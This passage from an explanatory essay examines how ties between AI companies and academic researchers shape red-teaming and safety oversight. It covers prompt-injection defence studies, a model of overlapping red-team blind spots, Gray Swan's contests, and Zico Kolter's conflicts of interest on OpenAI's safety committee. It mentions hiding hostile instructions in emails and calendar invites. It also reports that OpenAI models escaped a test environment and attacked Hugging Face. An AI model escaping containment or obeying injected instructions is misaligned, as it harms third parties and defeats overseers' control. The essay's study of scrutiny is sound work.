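The researchers attacked defences they had ties to, including StruQ, which Sitawarin had helped to invent and which failed in every case, and Google's Model Armor. But they did not test CaMeL, the defence that Debenedetti developed at Google, although five of them had worked on it. One innocent explanation is that CaMeL limits the damage from a successful attack, while the 12 defences they tested try to block or detect the attack itself. Still, somebody with no connection to CaMeL should attack it just as hard.

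This paper is strong evidence that company researchers can keep academic standards and publish the results, but much weaker evidence for the argument about access. Most of the defences were public, so a well-funded university laboratory could probably have done the same study. The results also did not threaten the launch of a new model, which is when an employer would have most reason to object.

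### How company ties could narrow scrutiny

An employer or sponsor can influence even an honest researcher's work. The researcher may choose projects that the company will support and drop those that would require months of arguing for permission.

Evaluators outside the company also depend on it. NPR found OpenAI's pilot programme for embedded evaluators much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised, but an evaluator who refused the terms would have seen even less. University labs can study public models without permission, but for unreleased models, or more computing than they can afford, they have to ask the companies they might criticise.

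Companies also decide what their employees publish. Carlini could respond to DeepMind's slow approvals by leaving, but a junior colleague may have no offers from competitors. Leaving doesn't let researchers publish work they have already done, because the results stay with the old employer.

The people who leave universities are hard to replace. Anthropic's red-team salaries start at $320,000, more than the $250,000 Amazon gives a university to support a contest team. When a professor moves to a company, the university also loses the students that professor would have trained, and journalists and regulators lose someone who could have assessed the company's claims without its permission. Anthropic hires more than a third of its past fellows, which means many newcomers never become independent researchers.

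People who move around a small field may also come to worry about the same things. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), Kolter said that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and others were becoming more alike and covered very similar dangers. He said this might be partly "group think", though he also believed the companies had identified legitimate concerns. They could, for example, be right about biological weapons and still all overlook another danger.

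### What studies of industry influence have found

The most pointed criticism of company funding is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Historians and medical researchers have closely studied tobacco companies' dealings with scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla find that technology companies similarly fund research to appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect what individual scientists study, and find academics receptive to their views.

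The comparison with the tobacco industry shows how money could change research, but not that it did so in any particular case. The industries' interests also differ, because tobacco companies had little to gain from proof that cigarettes cause cancer, whereas an AI company needs to know about many of its models' flaws. Kolter made this point about prompt injection in 2025, saying that nobody would use an agent that occasionally uploaded a company's private financial statements.

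An AI company has more to gain from research on ordinary security flaws than from research showing, for example, that customers return more often to a chatbot that flatters them. If company ties do narrow research, they should therefore have a greater effect on research into harms that are profitable, or that fall on people who are not customers, than on research into security flaws. Someone who looked only at prompt injection might see no effect.

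According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major US universities in its comparison. Citation counts suggest whose questions other researchers are taking up, but they don't measure the quality of the work.

The same study finds that only 4% of companies' papers and 6% of universities' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and the companies' own legal liabilities. It attributes companies' priorities to the growing influence of business incentives. This is reasonable, but the numbers show only an association between where people work and what they study. Universities may do hardly better because company influence has already spread to them, or because academics neglect these subjects for reasons of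 their own, such as a lack of data about how customers use the models.

The divide is much clearer on ethics and bias, which the study finds only academics still address. This could be because moving to a company narrows what people study, or because companies hire people who never worked on bias. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same researchers before and after they moved.

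### How two teams can miss the same flaws

Suppose the company that makes the email assistant hires two red teams, and each finds 80 of the assistant's 100 flaws. The number of flaws that both teams miss depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

If the two teams' misses are independent, the second team will on average miss 20% of the 20 flaws the first team missed, which leaves 4. If both teams miss exactly the same flaws, all 20 remain. Most pairs of teams probably fall in between.

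Let *p* be the share of flaws that each team misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The share that both teams miss is:

p² + rp(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent teams, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 flaws out of 100.

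| Correlation | Both teams find | Only one team finds | Neither team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The company cannot see the last column and can misread the other two. Teams with similar blind spots agree more often, which a manager might take as a sign that they have found nearly everything. A careful manager could estimate the total number of flaws with a method ecologists use to count animals, which multiplies the two teams' totals and divides by the number of flaws both found. This gives the correct total of 100 if the teams are independent, but only about 89 if their correlation is 0.5. In that second case the teams have found 88 flaws between them, so the manager would think one was left when there were 12.

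The calculation also affects whom the company should hire. Suppose the company replaces the second team with a weaker one that misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the first team. Only 8 flaws would then escape both teams (0.2 × 0.4 × 100), compared with 12 when the second team missed half as many flaws but thought too much like the first.

Suppose members of both teams studied in the same laboratory. They test the assistant by hiding hostile instructions in emails, attachments and calendar invitations, a method they learned from papers. Nobody asks what the assistant would tell a user's former husband who still has access to the family calendar. A social worker who cannot write attack code might raise that question immediately.

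The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure for any pair of real teams could be higher or lower. Movement between organisations should lower it when a university researcher joins a team of former network hackers, and raise it when teams hire from the same few laboratories, even if those teams work for rivals. Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr, for example, had already worked together on the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, so the three employers they represented in 2025 were not three independent sources of ideas.

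Shared tools can have the same effect. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). If all three relied heavily on its tools, an attack that those tools don't test for could get past all three. Kolter has warned about a similar risk, "correlated failures", in which one flaw affects many people because everyone uses the same few models.

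Amateurs can bring different ideas, but the work is getting harder for them. A lawyer from Melbourne performed best in Gray Swan's original contest. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than tricking a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team leading models. He still thinks a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and Gray Swan has added challenges for beginners.

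### Zico Kolter's three roles

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He also chairs the Safety and Security Committee that oversees OpenAI, and he co-founded Gray Swan, which tests models for OpenAI and its competitors. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as chief scientist. His website lists him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and also lists a role at the engineering company Bosch.

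Zico Kolter is well qualified to judge whether a model is safe. He and Fredrikson have studied attacks on AI for more than a decade, and in 2023 Kolter and colleagues showed how to automate attacks on ChatGPT. He has said, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing" (The Bradford Era, *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety*, 2024). O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, called Kolter a good choice.

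The position appears to be powerful. O'Brien writes that the committee can halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter described its power more modestly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had a part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

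#### The conflict of interest

Gray Swan has worked for OpenAI, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes Gray Swan's prompt-injection results. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Kolter's committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. Kolter may therefore have had to weigh evidence from a company he co-founded.

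He also has a commercial interest in how much testing AI companies buy. In 2025 he said that AI labs were the market for Gray Swan's assessment tools. Gray Swan might get some of the work if his committee demanded more outside tests, but it might lose OpenAI as a customer if the committee angered the company's executives by delaying a profitable model. A delay could also help Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are Gray Swan's customers too. An investor in Gray Swan, which has raised $40 million according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, would care about all of these effects. These interests favor different decisions, and there is no public evidence that any of them has affected his.

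OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment in 2024. Disclosure lets outsiders take a conflict of interest into account, but recusal goes further because it keeps the person out of the decision. When Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who advises the US government on AI, joined the committee in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself in his government job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair and mentions no recusal for him, but it was about Christiano's appointment, so it is little evidence of what rules Kolter follows.

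If Kolter recused himself from every discussion of Gray Swan's results, the committee would lose its specialist on the attacks those results cover. OpenAI could instead have another firm repeat the most important tests and let other committee members decide how much weight to give Gray Swan's results. Kolter could also sell any shares he holds in the company. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, announced in 2024 that he was giving up his stake.

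#### What the committee's chair knows best

Kolter's expertise may influence the committee more than his business interests do. In 2025 he divided the dangers of AI into three groups: outsiders who manipulate a user's AI, users who misuse it, and an AI that escapes human control. He said his academic research was mostly about the first two, which are also the main subjects of Gray Swan's tests.

When another speaker said they were probably more worried about companies' internal systems than about released products, Kolter replied that internal systems might one day be the greater concern, but he did not expect this "in the super near future". About 17 months later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Many other experts had also focused on released products, and Kolter had warned in the same conversation that people in his field could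 get stuck in one way of seeing the world. His answer shows how an assumption can leave a gap in scrutiny even when the person who holds it is careful and well informed.

Christiano's appointment should help fill that gap, because he has spent his career on the third danger. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is not a complete outsider, but he and Kolter are unlikely to overlook the same things.

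According to Sizov, Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents when Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of them. A duty of confidentiality may explain his silence, but the public still cannot tell whether the best-placed academic expert approved of what OpenAI did.

Kolter's workload may be as serious a problem as his conflicts. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is very critical of the company, questions whether the committee has enough staff and resources. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the OpenAI Foundation to provide both. By the campaign's count, Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, though Kolter attends that board's meetings as an observer. By that measure he has fewer conflicts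 than most of the other directors, but a professor with four roles will need capable staff to check what OpenAI tells him.

### How to test the two views

A fair experiment would give the same unreleased model to three groups: company employees, academics who have received company funding or worked at a company, and people with no such ties. All three groups would need the same access, time and computing power. Otherwise, the employees might find more flaws simply because they could see more. Judges who did not know who had found each flaw would then rate its severity.

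If movement strengthens scrutiny, the people with company ties should find more of the serious flaws, and the third group should add little. If movement narrows scrutiny, the third group should find whole kinds of flaw that the others missed, especially ones that would be expensive or embarrassing for the company. The judges should therefore record which flaws each group found as well as how many. If the organisers planted some flaws beforehand, so that they knew what everyone had missed, the judges could also use these records to estimate the correlation between the groups' misses.

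Even this design would not separate the effect of working at a company from the effect of who gets hired. Companies try to hire the best attackers, who would probably do well in the experiment wherever they worked. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing people with similar earlier records, or by comparing what the same people studied before and after changing jobs.

Gray Swan could collect some of the evidence cheaply. It could ask its community of at least 15,000 red teamers about their employers and funding. It also runs private contests in which vetted participants, under non-disclosure agreements, sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. However, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, and Fredrikson told Latent Space that many of the challenges are based on what such sponsors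 need. Gray Swan can use a contest like that to compare how well people find the flaws companies want to know about, but somebody else would have to choose the targets and pay for the prizes to compare how well they find other flaws.

Microsoft's gifts to 18 university labs offer another way to test for influence. Researchers could compare what those labs published before and after the gifts with the work of similar labs that Microsoft considered and turned down. If the funded labs began to publish fewer attacks on Microsoft's products and the others did not, that would be much better evidence of influence than data on where researchers work. This comparison would require Microsoft to disclose which labs it turned down.
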